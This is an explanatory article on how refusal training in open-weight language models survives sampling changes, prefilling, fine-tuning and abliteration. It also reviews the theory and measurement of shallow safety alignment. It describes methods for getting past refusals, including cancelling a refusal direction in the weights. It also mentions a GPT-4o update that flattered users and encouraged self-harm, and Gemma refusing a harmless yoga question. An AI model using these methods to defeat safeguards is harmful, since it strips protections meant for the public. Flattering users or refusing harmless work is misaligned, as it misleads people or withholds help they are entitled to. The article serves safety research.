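# Refusal training in open-weight language models: how well it holds when the user controls generation

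## How a language model generates text and learns to refuse

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A model that can explain how software works may also be able to write malware, so developers add a late stage of training, called refusal training, that makes the model likely to decline harmful requests.

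How well that training holds depends partly on who runs the model. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface (API). With an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama models, Alibaba's Qwen models or OpenAI's gpt-oss, anyone can download the trained parameters, called weights, and run the model themselves. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates from 2024 and 2025 that put the best open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. Whoever runs an open-weight model can also change the program that turns its output into text. Whether refusals survive such changes depends largely on the probabilities the model produces.

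### From scores to words

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and gives each a number. The model then computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Raschka notes in *autoregressive text generation* that the model does this at every position in the text, but only the scores at the last position matter for choosing the next token.

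A logit can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write it with an adjustable temperature T:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At a temperature of T = 1, the formula leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lowering the temperature widens the gaps between tokens, so the most likely ones get a larger share of the probability. Raising it narrows the gaps and makes unlikely tokens more probable.

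Besides temperature, the main sampling settings are top-k and top-p, which shorten the list of candidate tokens. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In both cases, the program sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1. A program can also always take the most likely token instead of sampling, which is called greedy decoding.

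The table below applies these settings to a vocabulary of five tokens with invented logits. Suppose a user has asked for something harmful and these are the candidates for the first token of the answer. Only "I" and "Sorry" lead into refusals.

| Token | Logit | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | Top-k, k = 3 (T = 1) | Top-p, p = 0.9 (T = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 6 | 69.3% | 87.9% | 48.9% | 70.5% | 73.1% |
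| Sorry | 5 | 25.5% | 11.9% | 29.6% | 25.9% | 26.9% |
| The | 3 | 3.5% | 0.2% | 10.9% | 3.5% | 0 |
| To | 2 | 1.3% | 0.03% | 6.6% | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0.5% | under 0.01% | 4.0% | 0 | 0 |

At T = 1, the three openings that do not refuse have a combined probability of about 5%. Doubling the temperature raises that to more than 21%, halving it lowers it to about 0.25%, and the top-p setting excludes all three. The weights are the same in every column. This example is only arithmetic. Real vocabularies are far larger, and a model can begin an answer with "The" and still refuse, so the effect of temperature on a real model has to be measured experimentally.

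Sampling settings came into use to improve prose. Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-2, a model from 2019, fell into repetitive loops when the program searched for the most probable text. Sampling from the full distribution produced gibberish, because tens of thousands of unlikely tokens together have a sizeable chance of supplying a bad one. Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p as the remedy. Sampling methods can also make output safer. *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of these methods by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), lists several that shift next-token probabilities away from toxic or unsafe output.

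### The program that does the choosing

One token is not an answer, so the program has to repeat the process. Charles University's *LLM Inference* (2025), a set of course slides, breaks the procedure into five steps:

1. Start with a sequence of tokens, the prompt.
2. Feed the sequence into the model.
3. Select the next token from the probabilities that the model returns.
4. Append that token to the sequence.
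5. Go back to step 2.

The program that carries out these steps is called the generation loop. The model supplies only the probabilities in step 2. Whoever writes or configures the loop controls step 3. Hugging Face's *Generation with LLMs*, the documentation for a popular software library, says "Anything goes in this step" as long as it produces a token. The loop also ends generation, usually when it selects a special token that marks the end of a text or when the answer reaches a maximum length. Developers often ship a file of recommended settings with the weights. The library loads this file by default, but the user can override every setting.

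The loop prepares the model's input too. In a chat it wraps the user's message in special markers, adds a marker that opens the model's turn, and passes all of this on as one sequence. The answer then grows at the end of that same sequence. In symbols, the model supplies

P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

the probability of the t-th token of the answer given the request x and the answer so far. Nothing in this calculation records whether the loop sampled the earlier answer tokens or somebody typed them in.

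### Training a model to refuse

Developers begin with a base model, a network that has learned to predict the next token across a huge body of text. It continues whatever text it is given and has not been trained to follow or refuse instructions.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known training method, which an OpenAI team used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The aim was to make the model follow instructions in general, not to make it refuse. Contractors first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained the model to imitate them. Contractors then ranked alternative answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, the language model answered another 31,000 prompts,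 the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model's weights towards higher scores.

Refusal training uses the same tools with harmful requests in the data. For the imitation step, *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives the quantity to minimise as a weighted sum:

α × (loss on harmful requests paired with refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless requests paired with helpful answers)

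The loss on each example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the example answer. A larger α puts more weight on safety but may make the model less useful.

Developers can also use training methods other than imitation. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares three kinds of training on base versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 8 or 9 billion parameters: plain imitation, imitation of answers that include reasoning about safety before a decision, and preference training, in which each request comes with one chosen and one rejected answer. Another option is reward training, in which the developer maximises the average reward of the model's answers minus a penalty. The penalty is β times the KL divergence (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another) between the model in training and a reference model, and it keeps the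 model from changing too much from its starting point.

All of these methods adjust probabilities rather than adding a rule, which would be code that checks the request and returns a refusal whatever the model computes. Imitation training raises the probability of the example refusal, but the effect weakens as that probability approaches 1. Going from 50% to 99% lowers the loss by 0.68, while going from 99% to 99.9% lowers it by only 0.009. A loss of exactly zero would require a probability of exactly 1, which softmax cannot produce because the exponential of any finite logit is greater than zero. Reward training scores answers that the model produces during training, so it doesn't correct a harmful answer too rare to appear in those samples.

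Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, call the result "probabilistic suppression" and contrast it with robust exclusion. They offer this as a hypothesis about the behaviour they observed, not as a finding about what the weights contain. It seems hard to dispute as a description of the mathematics, but measurements are needed to show how much probability remains in practice and how easily a user can reach the suppressed outputs.

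### Who controls which part

A built-in refusal is one that comes from the model's own weights. Providers of hosted models rarely rely on built-in refusals alone, and add external safeguards such as filters on requests and answers, account monitoring, and bans. An open-weight model can also ship with filters, but Casper and colleagues note that a user can trivially disable them.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model on the user's own machine |
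|---|---|---|
| Who sets the sampling? | The provider, which may let users adjust some settings | The user |
| Who writes the start of the answer? | Normally the model; some APIs let users supply it | The model or the user, as the user prefers |
| Who can edit the weights? | The provider, which may offer limited fine-tuning | The user |
| Who can filter or monitor? | The provider | Only the user |
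| Who can withdraw a faulty version? | The provider | Nobody, once copies are in circulation |

The table simplifies the contrast. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, observe that several providers' APIs also let users write the start of the answer. When a company hosts an open-weight model for customers, the company has the powers in the right-hand column, while its customers are in the position described in the left-hand column.

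The last row shows perhaps the starkest difference. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of the hosted model GPT-4o was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month by Casper and colleagues' count.

A user who wants an answer that the model would normally refuse can intervene at several levels, each deeper in the process than the last. The user can reword the prompt, which changes only x in the formula above, or adjust the sampling settings, which changes how the loop picks from the probabilities. The user can also sample repeatedly until an unlikely answer appears. A deeper intervention is prefilling, which fixes the opening tokens of the answer so that the model continues from words it might never have generated. At the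 deepest level, the user alters the weights or the activations (the intermediate values inside the network), for instance to cancel a refusal direction, a pattern in the activations whose removal largely stops the model from refusing. Only this last level of intervention changes the function that computes the probabilities.

A user of a hosted model always controls the prompt and can make repeated attempts for as long as the provider tolerates them. Access to the middle levels depends on what the API allows. A user of an open-weight model has access to all five levels, and no provider monitors what they do.

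### Measuring how often refusals fail

A jailbreak is any method that makes a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Researchers usually summarise how well one works as an attack success rate. In its simplest form, which *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) uses, this is the number of jailbroken conversations divided by the number of conversations. Many studies instead allow several attempts and count requests. With n requests and up to K answers to each, the rate is

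ASR = (1/n) × Σᵢ sᵢ,

where sᵢ is 1 if a judge accepts at least one answer to request i as harmful, and 0 otherwise. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model.

Whether a user gets a harmful answer can depend mostly on the number of attempts. If each answer has an independent chance p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. When p is 1%, this is about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 392.

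The figure of 392 comes from a 2023 comparison by researchers at Princeton SysML. They tested a method that varied the sampling settings and reported success on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 chat model, against 31% for an older attack. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that the new method had eight answers at each of 49 settings, or 392 chances per request, while the older attack had one. They conclude, rightly it seems, that the two success rates measure different things. In a related case, Nguyen and colleagues found that one attack on the model Vicuna led another by 32 percentage points, then trailed it by 50 after they changed how many answers each could collect. They had also changed how the first attack searched, so the number of answers may not explain the whole swing.

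Judges disagree at least as much. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, with 50 requests each. For an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, a judge that only looked for refusal phrases reported 96.0% success, while a language model that also scored how specific and convincing the answers were reported 2.7%. Part of the gap came from answers that simply translated the request back into English, as 31 of the 50 final Vicuna answers the team reviewed did. On an attack that wraps the request in fiction, the language model was more lenient than a third judge, a trained classifier, reporting 37.3% success where the classifier reported none.

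Chouldechova and colleagues express the effect of judge error in a formula. If α is the true success rate for single answers, the expected reported rate is

(true-positive rate × α) + (false-positive rate × (1 − α)).

A judge that classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly can still report different compliance rates for two models that both comply half the time. If the mix of false positives and false negatives differs between the models, the judge can report 60% for one and 46% for the other. Repeated attempts make false positives a bigger problem. If a judge mistakes one refusal in a hundred for compliance and its errors are independent, it would report that an attack succeeded on 63% of requests after 100 attempts at each, even if the model never complied.

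Failure rates also depend on the choice of requests. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, on which models "failed" 31% to 52% of the time without any attack. Some asked for information such as how adult websites charge for subscriptions. They judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of the ten requests about political activities. Of the other nine, they judged seven borderline and two plainly harmless. A high failure rate on such a set is therefore weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

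Struppek and colleagues took more care on all three counts. Their main set contains 179 unambiguously harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In their headline figures, they counted a success only when two separate judge models agreed. Their attack tries each request 115 times, so they also sent the plain request 115 times for comparison. They did not check whether the answers judged harmful were factually correct, which would have required specialists in those weapons.

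## What theory says about refusals stored as probabilities

Refusal training can make a harmful answer unlikely as a whole without making every part of it unlikely given the text before it. A user who prefills the opening of the answer may therefore still get the rest.

### The probability of a whole answer

By the chain rule, the probability of a whole answer is the product of its next-token probabilities:

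P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Grouping the first few tokens into an opening and the rest into a continuation leaves two factors:

P(harmful answer | x) = P(compliant opening | x) × P(harmful continuation | x, compliant opening)

Suppose that a trained model begins a compliant answer to a harmful request with probability 0.001, and that a harmful continuation follows such an opening with probability 0.9. The model then produces the whole answer with probability 0.0009. If the user supplies the opening, only the second probability applies, so the probability rises to 0.9 even though the weights are the same.

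The table compares this model with two others, again with invented numbers.

| | Compliant opening | Harmful continuation after it | Harmful answer in normal use | Harmful answer when the user supplies the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before refusal training | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Training changed only the opening | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0009 | 0.9 |
| Training changed only the continuation | 0.5 | 0.0018 | 0.0009 | 0.0018 |

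The two trained models are equally safe in normal use, so a test that only sends requests and counts harmful answers would give them the same score. Repeated sampling wouldn't distinguish them either, because a user of either model would need about 770 independent attempts for an even chance of one harmful answer. But when the user supplies the opening of the answer, one model is as unsafe as it was before training, while the other still almost never produces the harmful answer.

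*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) coined the term "shallow safety alignment" for the pattern in the middle row, where training changes the base model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of the answer. It also explains how developers could mistake this for success. Making refusal openings more likely in a model without safety training made it about as safe as a trained one, so training can achieve a good safety score by changing only the openings.

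### Why training changes the opening most

The example answers are part of the explanation. People who write refusals usually refuse from the first word and rarely write an answer that starts to comply and then breaks off. Imitation training raises the probability of each token in the example given the tokens before it, so every later token in a refusal is learned after a refusing opening, and no term in the loss covers what the model should do after a compliant one.

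Reward training can punish a harmful continuation only when one turns up among the model's own answers. Let p be the probability of a compliant opening and q the probability of a harmful continuation after it, so that the expected harm is p × q. If a separate logit controls each probability, the pressure to lower them is

- q × p(1 − p) on the opening's logit, and
- p × q(1 − q) on the continuation's logit.

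At the start, with p = 0.5 and q = 0.9, the pressure is 0.225 on the opening and 0.045, a fifth as much, on the continuation. By the time p has fallen to 0.001, the two pressures are about 0.0009 and 0.00009. The pressure on the continuation has shrunk 500-fold because only about one sampled answer in a thousand now begins compliantly, which leaves the model few examples from which to learn to recover after a compliant opening.

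*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) proves a general version of this for reward training with a KL penalty (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). Let hₜ be the expected harm of an answer given its first t tokens. The training signal at position t equals the covariance between hₜ and the change in the weights that would make token t more likely. If every token the model might choose there leaves the expected harm unchanged, the training signal is zero.

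Young defines the harm horizon as the point after which nothing can change the harm score. Beyond it, the harm term contributes no training signal, but the KL penalty still applies. That penalty is smallest when the model matches the one it started from, so leaving the later positions unchanged is optimal under the developer's training objective. More data or longer training wouldn't change that.

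The strict version of the result requires the early tokens to determine harm completely. In the example above they don't, because one in ten compliant openings leads to something harmless. If harm is scored as 0 or 1 and refusing openings never lead to harm, the opening accounts for about 90% of the variation in harm and the continuation for the other 10%. For such cases, Young gives an upper bound on the training signal at each position, which is smaller for positions that contribute less to the variation.

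Where the horizon falls also depends on how responses are scored. A reward model that only checks for a refusal can score a response from its first few words, but the training signal would reach further if the score depended on how specific and usable the instructions are, since that only becomes clear later in the text. Young's calculation of where training ends up also simplifies by treating the parameters behind each position as separate. A real model uses the same weights at every position, so a change prompted by the first token can also affect later ones, for better or worse.

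The result therefore applies only to one kind of training objective. Young shows that penalizing a model for failing to return to a refusal after a bad opening restores a training signal at later positions.

Preference training needs a slightly different explanation because its data does include compliant openings, since the rejected answer in each example may well begin by complying. However, the loss compares the probabilities of whole answers, so a model can make the rejected answer less likely by lowering the probability of its opening alone. Lowering that probability from 0.5 to 0.001 makes the entire answer 500 times less likely. Qi, Qiu and colleagues find in *Shallow Preference Signals* that the features distinguishing preferred answers are often concentrated in the early tokens, so the data may also lead training to change mainly the opening.

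### Predictable text teaches little

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that the cause is the base model's tendency to continue a text in the direction it has already taken. Once an answer has begun as a refusal, even a model with no refusal training can easily predict the rest, so training on the rest teaches it little.

Under their definition of autoregressive consistency, for any small number ε, there is a position after which the base model gives each next token of the example answer a probability above 1 − ε. Their argument assumes this holds for both the refusals and the harmful answers in the training data.

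The next step uses a property of softmax. When a token has probability p, a small change in its logit changes that probability at a rate of p(1 − p). The rate is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so a near-certain prediction barely responds to training. Proposition 2.1 in the paper turns this into a limit on the gradient, which measures how much a quantity changes when the weights change slightly. At late positions, the gradient of the next-token probabilities is smaller than

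C × √(2ε),

where C is the largest rate at which the logits can change with the weights. Proposition 2.2 applies the limit to the losses for imitation and preference training and concludes that the early tokens supply most of the gradient. This fills the gap that preference training left open. Even if a rejected answer shows the model a full harmful continuation, the base model already finds that continuation predictable, so the gradient there is small as well.

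Both propositions describe the very start of training. To extend them to many steps, Lyu and colleagues assume that the learning rate is small enough, given the number of steps, to limit how far the weights can move in total. The theorem doesn't cover training that moves the weights further.

The bigger difficulty is how predictable real text is. Lyu and colleagues took 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and measured the probability that the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B assigned to each next token. For both kinds of answer, this probability rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5. They note that this is high for ordinary prose, where several wordings would work equally well. They claim only a "soft" version of their assumption.

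That seems fair about the direction, but the proof uses the probability of the exact token. With ε = 0.5, the factor √(2ε) equals 1, and any softmax satisfies the limit whether or not the text is predictable. So at the level of predictability they measured, the proof doesn't guarantee that late gradients are small. The limit on the loss gradient also grows with the number of late tokens, so a long refusal needs an even smaller ε. Their account is a plausible mechanism with some supporting measurements, but it doesn't prove that real models must end up shallow.

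### The incomplete-learning account

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) offer an earlier explanation in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*. They argue that any training on sequences of tokens gives weaker signals to later positions. One reason they give is that later tokens depend on longer stretches of context, which dilutes the gradient. The other is that early tokens feed into every later prediction, so the weights behind them receive gradients from many terms of the loss. On this view, safety training starts to shift the model's preferences throughout the answer but completes the shift only near the beginning.

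The first reason is hard to accept as stated. These models are transformers, in which every position passes through the same number of layers and can draw directly on any earlier position, so a later token's signal doesn't have to travel back through a longer chain. Position can't be the full explanation either, because the training methods in *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) and *ShallowDefend* (2026) make the model reason about or assess a request, and the resulting changes aren't confined to the first tokens. Lyu and colleagues' explanation fits these cases more easily, because an assessment of a particular request is probably less predictable than the end of a stock refusal.

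Bach and colleagues look for incomplete learning by counting "base-favored tokens", which the base model rates as more probable than the trained model does. When a harmful request was followed by a compliant opening, they counted 45 of these tokens at the first three positions and 35 from the sixteenth position on. For harmless requests, the counts were 30 and 25. Most of these tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words.

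Base-favored tokens may not be a sign of incomplete training. Probabilities add up to 1, so training that raises some tokens must lower others, and any token it lowers is base-favored by definition. A high count could therefore mean that training changed the model a lot. The comparison also paired the base model of Llama 3.1 8B with the chat model of Llama 3 8B, so some of the difference may come from the change in Llama version.

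Their intervention is better evidence. They ran the base model alongside Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and, at every step, lowered the logits of tokens the base model favored, in proportion to the gap between the two models. When the attack supplied the first four tokens of a compliant answer, this adjustment cut its success rate from 47.5% to 0.2% and hardly changed scores on tests of general ability. The adjustment amplifies whatever training had changed, so its success suggests that the model still had some tendency to refuse after a compliant opening, but one too weak to prevail. It is limited as a safeguard for open-weight models because it runs inside the generation loop, where the user can leave it out.

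### Whether some prompt can always bring a behaviour back

The arguments so far concern a user who writes part of the answer. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) ask what a user can achieve with the prompt alone.

They describe the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad source before anyone has entered a prompt. A scoring function rates each sentence from −1 to +1 on some behaviour, such as politeness. Their main theorem needs three conditions:

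- The weight α is greater than zero.
- The average score of P₋ stays at or below some negative number γ, whatever the prompt.
- The two sources remain distinguishable. A further sentence drawn from P₋ must, on average, favour P₋ over P₊ by more than a fixed amount β, measured as a KL divergence, however much text has come before.

Under these conditions, a prompt exists that brings the model's expected score to within ε of γ or lower, and its length in sentences is

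(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4).

The proof treats each sentence in the prompt as evidence about which source the text comes from. A sentence typical of the bad source multiplies the odds in favour of that source by roughly e to the power β, and the model then continues as the more likely source would. The odds grow exponentially with the length of the prompt, so a short prompt can overcome even a tiny α. If α is one in a million, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives 3.5 sentences. Making the bad source another million times rarer adds only 2.8 sentences.

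In related results, two common precautions lengthen the required prompt. If the developer generates n answers and keeps the best-behaved one, the prompt grows by log(n)/β sentences, which is 1.4 for a thousand answers at the same β. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies count as evidence for the good source, so the user has to write more to overcome them. A user who controls the generation loop can avoid this by replacing the replies.

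Wolf and colleagues' abstract extends the result to "any behavior that has a finite probability", which is broader than the theorem. If a model produced a harmful sentence one time in a thousand, at random and regardless of what came before, the behaviour would have a non-zero probability, but no prompt could make it more common. The theorem doesn't apply to this model because a run of n harmful sentences has a probability of 0.001ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the model contains no persistently bad source with a fixed weight. Real language models depend heavily on context, and the mixture describes them much better than this example does. Still, the persistence and distinctness of the bad source make the behaviour easy to elicit, and a non-zero probability alone isn't enough.

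Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat. Nobody can extract the bad source from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used its text as a stand-in. After the chat model was given a few sentences of this text, its behaviour turned negative, roughly in line with the formula. A default safety prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. The behaviours tested were a lack of agreeableness and hostility to immigration, which are very different from giving detailed instructions for a weapon. The theorem also guarantees only that the next sentence will be bad.

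Their estimate of β was about five times larger for the chat model than for the base model. They conjecture that safety training may have made the bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, and so easier to single out with a prompt.

### Suppression and removal

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, put the difference between suppression and removal formally. They call training support-preserving if every answer that was possible before remains possible afterwards:

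P_before(y | x) > 0 implies P_after(y | x) > 0.

An ideal eliminator would delete every harmful answer, giving each a probability of exactly zero. No model that ends in a softmax can do this, because softmax never outputs zero. Even a network that has learned nothing, and treats 100,000 tokens as equally likely, gives every 100-token text a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, including the text of a working piece of malware. A non-zero probability is therefore no sign of dangerous knowledge. A more useful standard for removal is whether harmful continuations stay improbable after the user has chosen the opening, the prompt and the sampling settings.

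Dutt and colleagues also argue that a filter with a limited number of queries to the model cannot bring the rate of harmful output to zero. This can be true only if the filter must return one of the model's own answers, because a filter that can return a fixed refusal could block everything. In their experiments, a filter that chose the answer that looked least risky cut the harmful rate of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 42% with one query to 28% with 16 and 26% with 64. For a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model, the rates were 24%, 12% and 9%. They interpret the levelling-off as a floor above zero. However, both rates were still falling at the last step, and the outputs were labelled by keyword rules, whose errors could create such a floor. They state that their results do not show that alignment is impossible.

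None of these arguments determines the size of the second factor. The 0.9 in the opening example was an assumption, and in Bach and colleagues' test the model complied in fewer than half of the cases after a four-token compliant opening. A model can also change course later, and only experiments can show how often real models do. *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (2025) treats generation as a series of jumps between states and gives an example with two states. Training lowers the chance of leaving the favoured state from 0.3 to 0.23 after one update, to 0.16 after two and eventually to almost zero, while the chance of returning from the other state stays at 0.2. If the favoured state stands for refusing, this is an example of shallow training, in which the model learns to stay in a refusal but gets no better at returning to one. With a return chance of 0.2 per step, 89% of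 answers that started in the other state would still return at least once within ten steps.

The arguments are also silent on whether a harmful continuation would be any use. A fuller version of the calculation has a third factor:

P(useful harmful answer | x) = P(opening | x) × P(continuation | x, opening) × P(correct and usable | x, opening, continuation)

Supplying the opening sets the first factor to 1 but doesn't change what the model learned in pretraining, which still limits how likely a useful answer is. If only one harmful-looking answer in twenty would work, the probability of a useful one rises a thousandfold, from 0.000045 to 0.045. For a request whose answer is in any textbook, the third factor may be close to 1 and the harm small, since the user could have looked it up. For a difficult step in making a weapon, a model may produce fluent instructions that fail. Wolf and colleagues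 score the behavior a sentence shows, not whether it is true, so their theorem covers instructions that fail as well as ones that work.

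## Laboratory measurements of where refusal sits in a model

In 2024, two research teams measured how much a chat model's refusal depends on one small part of the model or its answer. One, from Princeton University and Google DeepMind, compared models with and without safety training at each position in the answer and found the biggest differences in the first few tokens. The other, led by Andy Arditi, found a single direction in the network's activations that largely controls whether a model refuses.

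### Refusal by position in the answer

The Princeton and Google DeepMind study, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. The team gave the models 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of misuse and used GPT-4 to judge whether the answers were harmful.

The chat models' refusals were repetitive. Llama 2 began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable". *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern with 50 harmful requests from another set. Every refusal from the Llama 2 chat model began with "I", and 96% began with "I cannot fulfill". Gu, Wang and colleagues suggest that people who write example refusals rely on stock phrases, and that training rewards those phrases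 whatever the request, so the model doesn't need to learn a different refusal for each one.

The Princeton and Google DeepMind team tested how much the phrases matter by fixing the opening words of the base models' answers. The table gives the share of answers that GPT-4 judged harmful.

| Fixed opening | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
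| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without a fixed opening, the chat versions gave harmful answers to 0% (Llama) and 2.1% (Gemma) of the same instructions. A fixed opening of a few words therefore made a base model about as safe as a chat model, which fits the base model's tendency to continue a text in the direction it has already taken. "I apologize" alone worked less well, presumably because an apology can be followed by almost anything.

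To check whether real training had changed mainly the opening, the team compared each chat model with its base model along the text of a harmful answer. A version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused supplied an answer y to each instruction x. At each position k, the team calculated the KL divergence between the two models' predictions for the next token:

Dₖ = Σᵥ P_chat(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) × log [P_chat(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) / P_base(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁)]

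The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The invented example from the previous section can be treated as two two-way choices, one at the opening and one at the continuation. If training changed only the opening, the divergence is 0.69 at the opening and zero at the continuation. If training changed only the continuation, the divergence is zero at the opening and 2.29 at the continuation.

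For both Llama and Gemma, the chat and base models diverged much more over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later. Once the answer was under way, the two predicted the next token in much the same way.

Some of the early divergence may not come from refusal training, because chat models also learn a style of answering that changes how any answer begins. The low divergence at later positions is more informative, but a small average could hide large changes at the few points where an answer might naturally switch to a refusal.

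The team therefore also tested behaviour directly, by fixing the first tokens of the harmful answers and letting the chat models continue. As the number of fixed tokens grew, the share of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%. For Llama 2 it was 42.1% with five tokens, 51.5% with ten, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 100 instructions from another set and also found that longer fixed openings succeeded more often.

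The rise in harmful continuations levelled off. Even after 40 tokens of a harmful answer, GPT-4 judged only 57% of Llama 2's continuations harmful. Either training had left some tendency to turn back, or some continuations were too poor to count. For this model, the chance of a harmful continuation after a compliant opening, which is the second factor in the earlier calculation, is closer to 0.6 than to the assumed 0.9.

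### How quickly fine-tuning undoes it

If refusal depends on a few token positions, a little further training might reverse it. The same team fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful instructions paired with harmful answers and measured its behaviour after every second weight update.

| Updates | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 22.4% |
| 4 | 76.4% |
| 6 | 87.9% |

The loss and the gradient were largest at the first few tokens, as the mathematics of softmax predicts, because the original chat model gave compliant openings very low probabilities. The fine-tuned model also differed most from the chat model at those positions.

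These measurements show that the opening changed most, but not that this change caused the harmful answers. A further experiment comes closer to showing cause. The team repeated the harmful training with a penalty that kept the first five positions near their original probabilities and left later ones much freer, and most refusals survived. This supports the view that much of the safety behaviour depends on the opening. The team therefore proposed protecting the opening during fine-tuning, alongside a separate remedy that trains models to return to a refusal after a harmful start.

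Harmless training data can weaken refusals too. Fine-tuning on a dataset of conversation summaries raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4% for Llama 2, but only from 1.8% to 2.0% for Gemma. Shallow training may make refusals easier to lose, but it doesn't determine how easily a particular model will lose them.

### A refusal direction inside the network

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer updates. Researchers often treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of change across the numbers, and many researchers suspect that models represent concepts such as truth or sentiment as directions.

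Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a single direction in a model's activations that controls refusal. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer. At every layer and recorded position, they subtracted the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones to get a candidate direction. They then used separate instructions to pick the candidate that was best at preventing refusals when removed and causing them when added, while changing little else.

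"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" identifies a direction in the activations linked to refusal in each of 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers removed the part of the activations that lay along this direction, at every layer and every token. The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 new harmful instructions. With the direction removed, refusals fell sharply in every family, and a separate safety classifier rated many of the new answers unsafe.

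Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. The evidence supports this well as a claim about control in these models, but it is less clear what the direction represents. Because they compared harmful requests with harmless ones, the direction could combine a representation of harm with a tendency to refuse. Gemma's reason for declining the yoga question fits that reading.

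A user can make the removal permanent by editing the weights so that no part of the network can write along the direction. This has the same effect as cancelling the direction while the model runs. The edit became known as abliteration, a term for which *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 blog post by Maxime Labonne. The method needs no harmful example answers and no further training. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost for a model with 70 billion parameters at under $5.

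The edited models could still follow instructions, including instructions to be safe. Llama 2 7B has a default safety prompt, which whoever runs the model can leave out. On one benchmark, the edited version gave harmful answers to 22.6% of requests with the prompt and 79.9% without it.

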